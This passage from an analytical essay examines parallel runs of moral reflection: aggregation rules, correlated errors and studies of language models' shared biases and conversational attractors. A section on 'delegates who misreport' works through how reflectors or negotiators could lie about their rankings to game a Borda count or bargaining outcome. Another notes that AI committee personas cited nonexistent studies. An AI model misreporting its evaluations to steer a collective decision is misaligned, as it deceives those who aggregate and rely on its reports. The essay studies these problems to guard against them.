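Newberry and Ord argue that a moral parliament resists fanatics because a party's strength depends only on its number of delegates, and it can't gain seats by declaring everything a matter of life and death. They are right about the seats, but a lone delegate can still threaten to vote for something terrible. If the others believe that this vote creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, they will make large concessions to change it. Counting the votes by plurality prevents the catastrophe, but the delegate still wins the concessions. An experimenter could stop blackmail by forbidding delegates to propose options that they don't sincerely favour, but a delegate who sincerely favours the catastrophe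 could still win concessions.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a small minority can block one narrow thing, but steering humanity into a narrow slice of the future requires agreement from nearly everyone. A fanatic who wants to block everything except her own favourite is in effect trying to steer humanity in this way, so she cannot do it alone, even though the rule gives more weight to strong feeling.

### Delegates who misreport

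Reflectors who know how their reports will be combined may have a reason to lie. For example, in a Borda count with 55 runs in view 1, M beats A by 200 points to 165 if everyone is honest. But if all 55 runs rank M third, with 40 putting C second and 15 putting B second, A wins with 165 points to C's 155, M's 145 and B's 135. If view 1 had only 45 runs, this would not work, because A would have 135 points and the other three options would share 465, so at least one of them would have 155 or more.

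Bargainers can misreport too, although exaggerating every score by the same factor doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the runs have their original split of 45, 35 and 20, the lottery is the fallback, and view 1's negotiator says that M is worth 5 to her instead of 7. M now appears barely better for her than the lottery, so the solution becomes roughly an 18 per cent chance of A and an 82 per cent chance of M. Her true expected score rises from 7 to about 7.5.

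MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord dismiss the problem of lying for moral theories, because a person knows what the theories she is considering imply. Newberry and Ord note that someone who imagines a parliament can stipulate that its members don't lie. Neither answer covers a reflector who has come to care about the galaxies and knows that her report will be counted. The experimenter can ask her for verdicts on a long list of cases before anyone knows what the decision is about, and work out her ranking of A, B, C and M from those. The experimenter can also keep the combining rule secret, or choose it by lot after the reports are in, so that the reflector can't easily tell which lie would help.

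### Comparing what is at stake

If M scored only 2.1 on view 1, 3.1 on view 2 and 4.1 on view 3, every run would still rank the options as before, so M would still win all its pairwise votes and the Borda count by the same margins. But people who hold views 1 and 2 would now prefer the lottery to M, and their negotiators would refuse M. Rankings can't distinguish a good compromise from a bad one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would answer that the Borda count is for views that only rank the options, and that the comparison should use scores wherever they exist.

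Bargaining and the parliament use a limited kind of stakes, which is how much an issue matters to a view compared with the other issues that view covers. These stakes affect the result only if the negotiators discuss several issues together. In one case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is equally unsure between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of extinction or to helping homeless people. The money matters a great deal under utilitarianism and the killing only slightly, while the reverse holds under common-sense morality. If she treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them together, it is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which follows each theory on the issue that matters more to it. On a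 scale from −10 to 10, this package scores 9 under both theories, compared with an average of 0 for the coin tosses.

So the answer depends on how many issues are included, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the problem is general. Approaches that don't compare stakes between theories, including the Borda count, can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite sequence according to every theory involved. Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament has this fault. It disappears if the delegates settle every future choice in one session, but nobody could work out what such a session would decide. They think the fault is close to unavoidable for an approach that resists fanatics.

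As a middle course, the planners could put the galaxies on the same agenda as other questions the runs answered, such as the treatment of animals or the fate of the Earth. View 3's delegates might then give up C entirely in return for something they care about more.

### Choices that cannot be undone

A vote of 55 to 45 is a reasonable way to choose next year's budget, because the losers can try again, but a decision to build cities around distant stars is much harder to reverse. A majority is a poor reason to do something permanent if a fresh batch of 100 runs would reverse the result 13 per cent of the time, or if a different mixture of economists and historians would reverse it every time.

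The experimenter could add waiting as a fifth option. Suppose every view scores another century of reflection at 6.5. M beats waiting by 80 runs to 20, and on average by 6.8 to 6.5, so both voting and averaging favor sending the ships at once. But these scores omit the main benefit of waiting, which is that it might reveal which views are mistaken. Each score comes from a reflector who has finished, and someone who is sure of view 1 sees no benefit in finding out whether view 1 is wrong. That benefit matters only to a person who has read all 100 reports and doesn't know which to believe. She has to add it herself, because no method of combining the endpoints can recover it.

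This is a better argument for Yudkowsky's asymmetry than the claim that inaction is safe, because inaction isn't always safe. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, and a civilisation that waits for 90 runs in 100 to agree may wait until there is nothing left to decide about. The asymmetry makes sense when delay does little harm and the runs might still converge. When delay causes irreversible losses, doing nothing is another option with its own scores, and somebody has to compare it with M like any other.

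M comes out best of the four options on nearly every method because the example gave it scores of 7, 7 and 6. In real runs, there may be no option that every view rates so highly, and then the outcome would depend on the choice of rule, disagreement point and starting points. Even a unanimous vote would not help if all the voters had made the same mistake.

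## Why does drift that all copies share defeat the method?

Comparing runs exposes an error only if some of the runs don't make it. Suppose the runs all consider how much weight a person should give to the welfare of strangers, and each ends with a number from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as to her own family). We can split the endpoint of run i into three parts:

$$E_i = V + D + e_i$$

V is the answer that good arguments alone would lead to, D is the shared drift, and e covers accidents that happened only in that run, such as hearing a moving story just before the end.

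Subtracting one endpoint from another cancels V and D, so a comparison shows only the accidents. Averaging a thousand endpoints removes nearly all of the accidents but leaves V + D. If V is 60, D is −25 and the accidents have a typical size of 5, nearly all the endpoints will fall between 20 and 50, with an average very close to 35. Without any drift, they would have the same spread around 60. Parallel runs are therefore good at revealing scattered errors, but their spread doesn't show how far the whole cluster has moved, so the experimenter can mistake a shared error for consensus.

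### What the copies have in common

Keeping the runs apart doesn't make them independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes will still be correlated if they heard the same witnesses, think in the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room. Reflectors who never meet can have at least four causes in common:

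- The same brain or model. A thousand copies of the nurse have the same temperament and the same blind spots. If she can't feel any difference between a million deaths and a billion, neither can they.
- The same library. If no book in it mentions that fish may feel pain, every run may neglect fish.
- The same selection for persuasiveness. Reflectors repeat the arguments that grip them and forget the rest. Suppose an argument's grip is the sum of its soundness and its charm, which are unrelated, and charm varies twice as much. If both follow a bell curve, about four-fifths of what lifts the most gripping arguments above the average is charm. Since people tend to find the same things charming, separate runs will tend to keep the same arguments.
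- The same designers, who chose the questions, the library, the advisers and the rule for stopping.

Carlsmith's imagined idea that captures every version of him on the way to full information would be the extreme case. His blog, Hands and Cities, also gives a less exotic example, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A machine that produces bliss strongly rewards the brains of people who spend time in it, and they regularly come to think that such time is the highest good. Suppose every run has access to a machine like this, each reflector has a 1 per cent chance per year of trying it, and nobody who tries it changes her mind again. After a thousand years, only about one run in 23,000 will have avoided the machine. In the rest, the reflectors will all recommend it, even though they tried it at different times and for different reasons.

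### The effective number of runs

The harm from common causes depends on r, the average correlation between the errors of two runs. r is 0 if the runs err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and r is 0.2, learning that one run was wrong raises the chance that another was wrong to 52 per cent.

When each run's error has variance σ², the average of n runs has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent runs would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of runs:

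$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Correlation r | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand runs are about as informative as five independent ones, and a million would still be slightly less informative than five. The formula comes from survey statistics, where you learn less from interviewing twenty people in one village than from interviewing twenty people across the country. Leslie Kish named this loss of precision the "design effect" in 1965, according to a handbook chapter from the UN Statistics Division. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem in combining sources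 with correlated errors and called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low".

A better voting rule won't recover much of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that established methods of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between a panel of language models and an equally skilled panel of independent voters, even when they had access to the right answers. Borda counts and moral parliaments combine the runs' views but add no information about V.

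*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, which depends on the pattern of shared errors as well as the average correlation. Consider two invented batches of 1,000 runs. In the first, the library is sometimes good and sometimes poor, so all runs have either a 22 or a 41 per cent chance of error, with equal probability. In the second, each run has a 30 per cent chance of error, but there is also a 2 per cent chance that a captivating idea leads every run to the same wrong view. The average correlation is about 0.045 in both, which makes each batch worth about 22 independent runs. The majority in the first batch is almost never wrong, but the majority in the second is wrong one time in fifty, when all the runs agree on the wrong view.

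Calculating r also requires knowing which runs were wrong. Hossain and Kohli could check their models against answers that people had already supplied. An experimenter in ethics could use questions whose answers she is already sure of, such as whether torturing children for fun is wrong. But the runs will probably all get those right, so she would learn little about how their errors are correlated on population ethics.

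### Juries that saw the same evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to favour using many runs. If voters choose between two answers, each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

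Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that real juries rarely satisfy the independence condition. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent man's hair to the scene of a crime. If an observer who knows he is innocent learns that the first ten jurors voted to convict, she will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to convict too. Under Condorcet's assumptions, she would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten. In Dietrich and List's model, guilt or innocence affects the evidence, the evidence affects the votes, and the jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, its majority converges on the verdict an ideal reader of the evidence would give, so the probability that the majority is right converges on the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

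Suppose the evidence points to the truth 75 per cent of the time and each juror reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. A single juror is then right 60 per cent of the time, the same as Condorcet's voter.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 75% |

The correlation between two jurors in the last column is only 0.125, but that is enough to keep the majority's accuracy at 75 per cent. When the evidence is misleading, extra jurors make a wrong verdict more likely, because a single juror has a 30 per cent chance of misreading the evidence and so reaching the right verdict, while the majority of a 101-member jury has almost none. Dietrich and List add that if the law requires more certainty than the evidence can support, even a unanimous vote by ten million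 jurors isn't enough to convict.

In parallel runs, the library and the reflector's own intuitions serve as the evidence. A thousand runs can establish very precisely what a careful person would conclude from that evidence, but not whether the evidence is good.

Both theorems assume a correct answer that doesn't depend on the voting. An idealising subjectivist may deny this about values, but she still has a version of the problem. For her, V is where the runs would have ended without any change she would have called a corruption, and agreement between corrupted runs is no evidence that they ended there.

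### Agreement as a reason for suspicion

Suppose the experimenter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the library contains an unsound idea that convinces every reflector who meets it, in which case the runs are certain to agree. Otherwise reflection is sound, and the runs agree half the time.

| Possibility | Before the runs | Would the runs agree? | After they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal attractor | 10% | Yes | 18% |
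| Sound reflection that converges | 45% | Yes | 82% |
| Sound reflection that doesn't converge | 45% | No | 0% |

If the runs agree, only sound convergence and a universal attractor remain possible. The probability of sound convergence rises from 45 to about 82 per cent, so the experimenter has good reason to be more confident in the conclusion. But the probability of an attractor also rises, from 10 to about 18 per cent, and the odds of sound convergence against an attractor are still 45 to 10. Another thousand runs from the same source won't change those odds, because the new runs would agree in either case. If the runs disagreed, the experimenter could rule out a universal attractor, but not one that captures most runs and misses a few.

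Agreement should worry her more if she thinks sound reflection is less likely to converge. If she thought it would converge only one time in ten, agreement would raise the probability of an attractor from 10 to 53 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection converges, so they should be more suspicious of unanimous runs than someone who expects convergence.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, and Carlsmith offers a reason to think the true one is lower. He found it hard to reconcile an idea that takes over every version of him with the view, which he associates with David Hume, that facts alone don't dictate values. If a fully informed mind can value anything, no idea should be able to capture every mind. But an attractor can defeat the experiment by capturing only the kind of mind the experimenter used, and nearly all human beings respond to flattery, fear and pleasure.

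### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. N-version programming aims to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and using the output that most of the versions agree on. Cost used to limit its use, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

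For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students the purpose of the experiment and told them not to discuss their work. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

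Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the first analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

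The students made some of the same mistakes without copying one another. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would make the problem a common cause of the errors. Population ethics may well have such parts too, since everyone who works on it has to compare populations too large to imagine.

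The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to others. They answered sharp criticism from defenders of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation between faults debatable in a later study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson's result shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates together greatly underestimates how often they fail together, but it doesn't show that using several versions is useless.

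Knight and Leveson could count the joint failures because they had a trusted 28th program to check the others against. They admitted that all 28 might share a fault, which the tests would have missed. Some engineers had proposed testing without a trusted program, by assuming that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. Parallel reflection has to do without an equivalent of the trusted program, because no moral theory has been checked as thoroughly as the 28th program, which had passed several million tests.

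### Runs that lack the cause

Comparing runs cancels out the shared drift, D, because every run has it. To detect a common cause, the experimenter needs some runs without it and can get them in several ways.

She could start with more varied people. Suppose the errors of two runs by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two runs by different people 0.1. A thousand runs by the nurse are then worth about 2 independent runs. Twenty-five runs by each of 40 people are worth about 9, and one run by each of a thousand people is worth about 10, which is the limit however many people she adds. Using varied people removes the quirks of one brain, but it leaves whatever all people have in common and the influence of the library and the designers, just as using two universities left the mistakes about angles. It is also less useful to a subjectivist who wants to know what is valuable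 for the nurse.

Separately built minds, such as AI systems with different designs and makers, could remove the human brain as a common cause of drift. An idea that persuades people by exploiting their loneliness might not affect them. But if they learned to reason from human writing, they would still share that influence with us and with each other. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated at 0.34 even between model families, compared with 0.53 within one. A mind that had never read human writing would be a much better check, but we might not understand its conclusions. It might also be worse at ethics, and adding less competent voters can make a majority less reliable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

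Short runs can serve as controls for causes that take time to work. In the bliss machine example, about 90 per cent of the reflectors would still be untouched after ten years. If the ten-year runs split among three views while the thousand-year runs all recommend the machine, the experimenter knows that something happened in between and can look for the point where each run changed. She can then start another hundred runs without the machine, and if those don't converge, the earlier agreement depended on it. That wouldn't show whether the machine corrupted the reflectors or taught them something. Short runs also can't control for a cause present from the first day, such as the reflector's temperament or a gap in the library.

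Another option is to search for arguments that move everyone. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out how several components might fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on separate designs to protect them from common faults. For moral arguments, a team could try them on very different people, pick out those that move everyone, and then try to write equally persuasive arguments for the opposite conclusions. If the team succeeds, the original arguments probably persuade more through technique than through content. The team can leave such arguments out of some runs and see whether the endpoints change.

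This addresses the selection for persuasiveness more directly than the other remedies, but the searchers have human brains too, and an argument that captures everyone will capture them. A search that finds nothing also proves little. If the team tests 3,000 arguments drawn at random and none captures everyone, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or a thousand such arguments in a library of a million. Reflectors remember and repeat what grips them, so a long run is likely to find some of these arguments. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found a similar limit with software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

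All of these remedies still depend on the designers, who choose the varied people, commission the separate minds, decide how short the short runs are and judge which arguments look suspicious. Separate teams could each write their own questions, library and stopping rule. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software experiment that tried something similar by giving programmers three specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so a misunderstanding of his could have reached every version. Separate teams would avoid relying on one author, but if they all trained in the same few philosophy departments, they might still leave the same books out of their libraries.

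## Are parallel runs of a language model independent of one another?

The best remedy for shared drift is to use runs that lack its cause. Nobody can yet restart a simulated nurse a thousand times. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the only reflecting systems that people can now copy and rerun at will. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, and companies then train them further to be helpful and harmless.

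If an operator puts the same question to a language model in a thousand fresh sessions, no session can influence another, but the sessions aren't fully independent because the same training shapes them all. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) makes this point about simulated survey participants, treating additional answers from one model as repeated samples of one system rather than extra respondents.

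### Order and wording

The simplest test of path dependence in a model is to reverse the order of the options in a moral question. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did this with highly ambiguous scenarios, and the verdict changed in 14.3 per cent of pairs. After further training that rewarded the model for moral arguments it had scored itself, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. But the trained model was hardly better at judging conflicts between two people. It sided with whichever person was telling the story in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 before. It also accepted the framing in a user's question slightly more often. Runs with shuffled options would therefore agree more often after training, although the model's verdicts still depended on who was telling the story.

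If a model answers yes both when asked whether it approves of a sacrifice and when asked whether it opposes it, it may be biased toward the word "yes", the option printed first, or agreement with whatever statement the question contains. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these biases by putting 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million separate sessions, varying the question, the printed order and the answer labels. He measured each effect on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the total was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last.

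GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed this test, because its total was −0.08, which could be chance. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to give the affirmative verdict however he phrased the question, an effect of +0.42. An experimenter who checked Luna with yes-or-no questions and then used lettered options in the real deliberations would have an undetected bias in her results.

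Huang tested the ten models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, and every configuration had at least one such bias. The newest models were not the least biased, although all the biases of Claude Opus 5 were small when it reasoned as much as possible. He got steadier results from numerical ratings in many equivalent forms, and from free-text decisions that a second model then classified. He calculated his margins of error by counting each dilemma, rather than each session, as one observation, so the 1.35 million sessions provide at most 18 observations for any comparison.

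Huang's work built on *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four experiments. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, considered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. In the dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. The models showed the same biases in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from an internet forum. People's answers stayed relatively stable.

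It is unclear whether models are generally more sensitive than people to order and wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which framing shifted models' moral judgements more than people's, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls the question unsettled. The size of the framing effect in people is also uncertain, since correcting for missing studies more than halved the average effect.

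Swapping the order of two options is also a much smaller change than reordering the arguments in a long deliberation. People judge a bad deed less harshly after hearing about a worse one. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of when models recommend deception, presented each dilemma by itself and lists this as a limitation, so it doesn't show whether models' judgments shift in this way.

### How alike are the answers?

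Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a 42-question survey about human nature, knowledge, morality and the purpose of life. Each model took it ten times. On about half of the survey's 119 possible positions, every model gave the same answer every time. For example, they all described the social and political order as unjust, and human beings as both rational and irrational. They disagreed most about questions such as whether morality has a transcendent source and whether the group comes before the individual. Nobody has given this survey to a large human sample, so we can't tell whether eight people would have agreed less. The models also took a second survey, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, which 5,171 adults have answered. The models rated the world below the human average on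 all four and differed from one another less than people do.

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

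Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their own 750 time metaphors. Neither team asked people to write metaphors, so neither knows how many would have chosen a river.

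Similar mistakes matter more for parallel reflection than similar metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore get better at reflection but become less useful as checks on one another.

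The companies' later training may be one common cause. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the second survey to two versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version trained only on text answered within the human range on three of the four scales, while the version with later training fell below that range on the same three. In the fourth experiment by Cheung and colleagues, the text-only version of Llama 3.1 lacked the biases toward inaction and "no", but the chatbot version had both. Both results concern Llama 3.1, so they are weak evidence about other companies' training.

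### Playing other people

Simulating varied people would make the runs less alike, and the easiest way to do so is to tell the model whom to play. In *Human-like moral judgments*, however, varying the described person's age, gender and student status changed the moral judgements only weakly. The study also found that simulated people sometimes matched real people's judgements but not the motives behind them. Simulated and real people could therefore condemn the same act for different reasons, and might disagree about another case.

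Such descriptions also predict little about real people. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which personal attributes usually explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in how people labelled texts. If this holds for moral views, and a model gives each persona the average answer of the people who fit its description, the simulated answers would have less than a tenth of the real variance, and less than a third of the real standard deviation. Richer descriptions may help. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, political ideology and personality predicted the personas' moral judgements better than the other attributes.

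Models also tend to exaggerate the majority view, according to earlier work cited in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared people and models on who should receive a transplant, found that the models lacked people's indecision. This could make reflection seem to converge when it doesn't. Suppose 60 per cent of real people hold some view, but 90 per cent of simulated people do. Ten randomly chosen real people would all hold it less than 1 per cent of the time, while ten simulated people would all hold it about a third of the time.

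Models can also miss changes in meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping the wording similar. People changed their ratings, but the models' ratings stayed nearly the same. Simulated reflectors may therefore respond to where an option appears but ignore a new fact about the victim.

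Researchers have tried to make personas more faithful by basing them on interview transcripts or by training models on large surveys, with conflicting results. *The threat of analytic flexibility* reports one study in which models trained this way accurately reproduced the spread of human answers, and another in which small changes to the prompt format had large effects. Distant cultures may be especially hard to simulate. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

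### Conversations between copies

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4 describes what happened when copies of Claude talked to each other. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in more than 90 per cent of conversations the copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended in exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

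One possible explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If every message made the tone 5 per cent stronger, it would be almost 19 times as strong after 60 messages.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven models. Each model had five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, beginning with "Hello!" and with no set task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached spiritual bliss in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The first four models come from different companies, so the attractor isn't peculiar to Anthropic. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which stage each conversation had reached, so any error in its judgement would affect all the results.

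The conversations also shifted several models' answers to the worldview survey toward moral relativism, determinism and the belief that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanations. The shift toward relativism appeared whether or not the conversation ended in bliss. The setup instruction alone changed some answers, but the conversation changed more.

This is the closest these studies come to measuring shared drift. Without the models' earlier answers, an experimenter might take their relativism for a considered conclusion. But the measurement is based on only six conversations, since six models took the survey, each after just one of its five. It also isn't clear that the change was for the worse. After the conversations, most of the models responded more safely to dangerous requests, and a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

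Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate a controversial policy for 20 turns on each of 20 topics, with one copy arguing for the policy and the other against it. Judged by text similarity, the endings clustered by model, and repeated debates ended similarly. When the copies had no assigned side, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok 4.1 more favourable to the proposals and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. This resembles the invented pattern in which the person decides the outcome, with the model in place of the nurse or the monk, so a thousand debates between copies of Grok would mostly show what Grok tends to say.

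When different models took part in the same conversation, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model talked to itself, but some models moved much further than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku about 27 per cent. The endpoint of a mixed group may therefore depend mostly on the member that moves least. These distances measure differences in the style and content of the messages, not the quality of the arguments.

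### Simulated ethics committees

ADEPT, a working system that resembles Leike's simulated assemblies on a small scale, has language-model personas act out an ethics committee. *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the preprint *Simulating Ethics* (2025), describes a test in which the committee had to choose among four policies for a hospital with too few ventilators during the COVID pandemic. Each of the six members made an opening statement, answered the others and cast a secret vote.

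ADEPT's developer ran two committees that shared four of their six members. Three of the policies received votes. One gave ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reviewed each patient every 48 hours, and moved the ventilator to someone else if the patient's outlook had worsened sharply. Another also ranked patients by prognosis but broke ties with a lottery that slightly favoured health workers and people from deprived areas. A third never took a ventilator away from a patient unless treatment had become futile.

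| Member | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassign | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassign | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Never take away |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not a member |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not a member |
| Kantian deontologist | not a member | Never take away |
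| Legal adviser | not a member | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but three of the four members who sat on both committees changed their votes, so the verdict may be less robust than the matching totals suggest. The post attributes the nurse's change to the legal adviser, who warned that reassigning ventilators might be unlawful. If so, the second committee had information that the first lacked, and the difference isn't due to path dependence alone. Each committee also met only once, so some members might have voted differently if the same committee had met again. The personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so an invented fact could sway a committee.

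Other researchers have run many more deliberations, though much simpler ones. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, pairs of personas who disagreed about a dilemma argued for up to five turns and rated their own position after each turn. Liberal and open-minded personas persuaded their opponents more often. Many separate debates might therefore lean the same way because personas with certain traits are more persuasive, whatever the merits of their views.

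*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models answering alone with the same models discussing in pairs and groups of three. In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to benefit others, all six found the harm more acceptable after discussion. The study could attribute this change to discussion only because it had the solo answers for comparison.

### What makes the runs more independent?

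Adding other model families helps, but the measured gain is small. In *SynthAVE*, where language models checked product labels, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Its error correlations imply a ceiling of about 1.9 effective judges if all come from one family and 2.9 if each comes from a different family, so even with unlimited judges, using new families adds only about one effective judge. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli got a similar result when nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. They were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

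Kim and colleagues found that, in their larger collection, pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. But pairs that shared neither still chose the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. All these tasks had agreed right answers, unlike disputed moral questions.

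Prompts can add variety with less effort. Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied answers from models by changing only the prompt. In parallel reflection, this might bring out arguments that a model rarely gives by default, but the same model would still judge how strong they were.

Training models differently may make their runs more independent. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments, lacked both of the biases that Cheung and her co-authors found in the chatbot version. An experimenter could use runs of models like Centaur, or of models that have only learned from text, to avoid one common cause of bias. These models would still have learned from most of the same human writing as the chatbots.

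Human participants are probably the best source of independence, though none of these studies measured how much adding people to a panel of models would help. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were. This advantage would shrink if the people prepared by asking the same chatbot.

None of these experiments tested long moral reflection by models. Most of the moral tests asked for a verdict on one case at a time, and the longest conversations ran to 60 messages with no moral problem to solve. No experiment gave copies of a model the same moral arguments in different orders, let them reflect until their views settled, and then compared their final views. We therefore don't know how strongly the errors of such runs would be correlated. We also don't know whether copies with a hard question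 to work on and a library to consult would avoid the attractors that copies without a task drift into, or only take longer to reach them.
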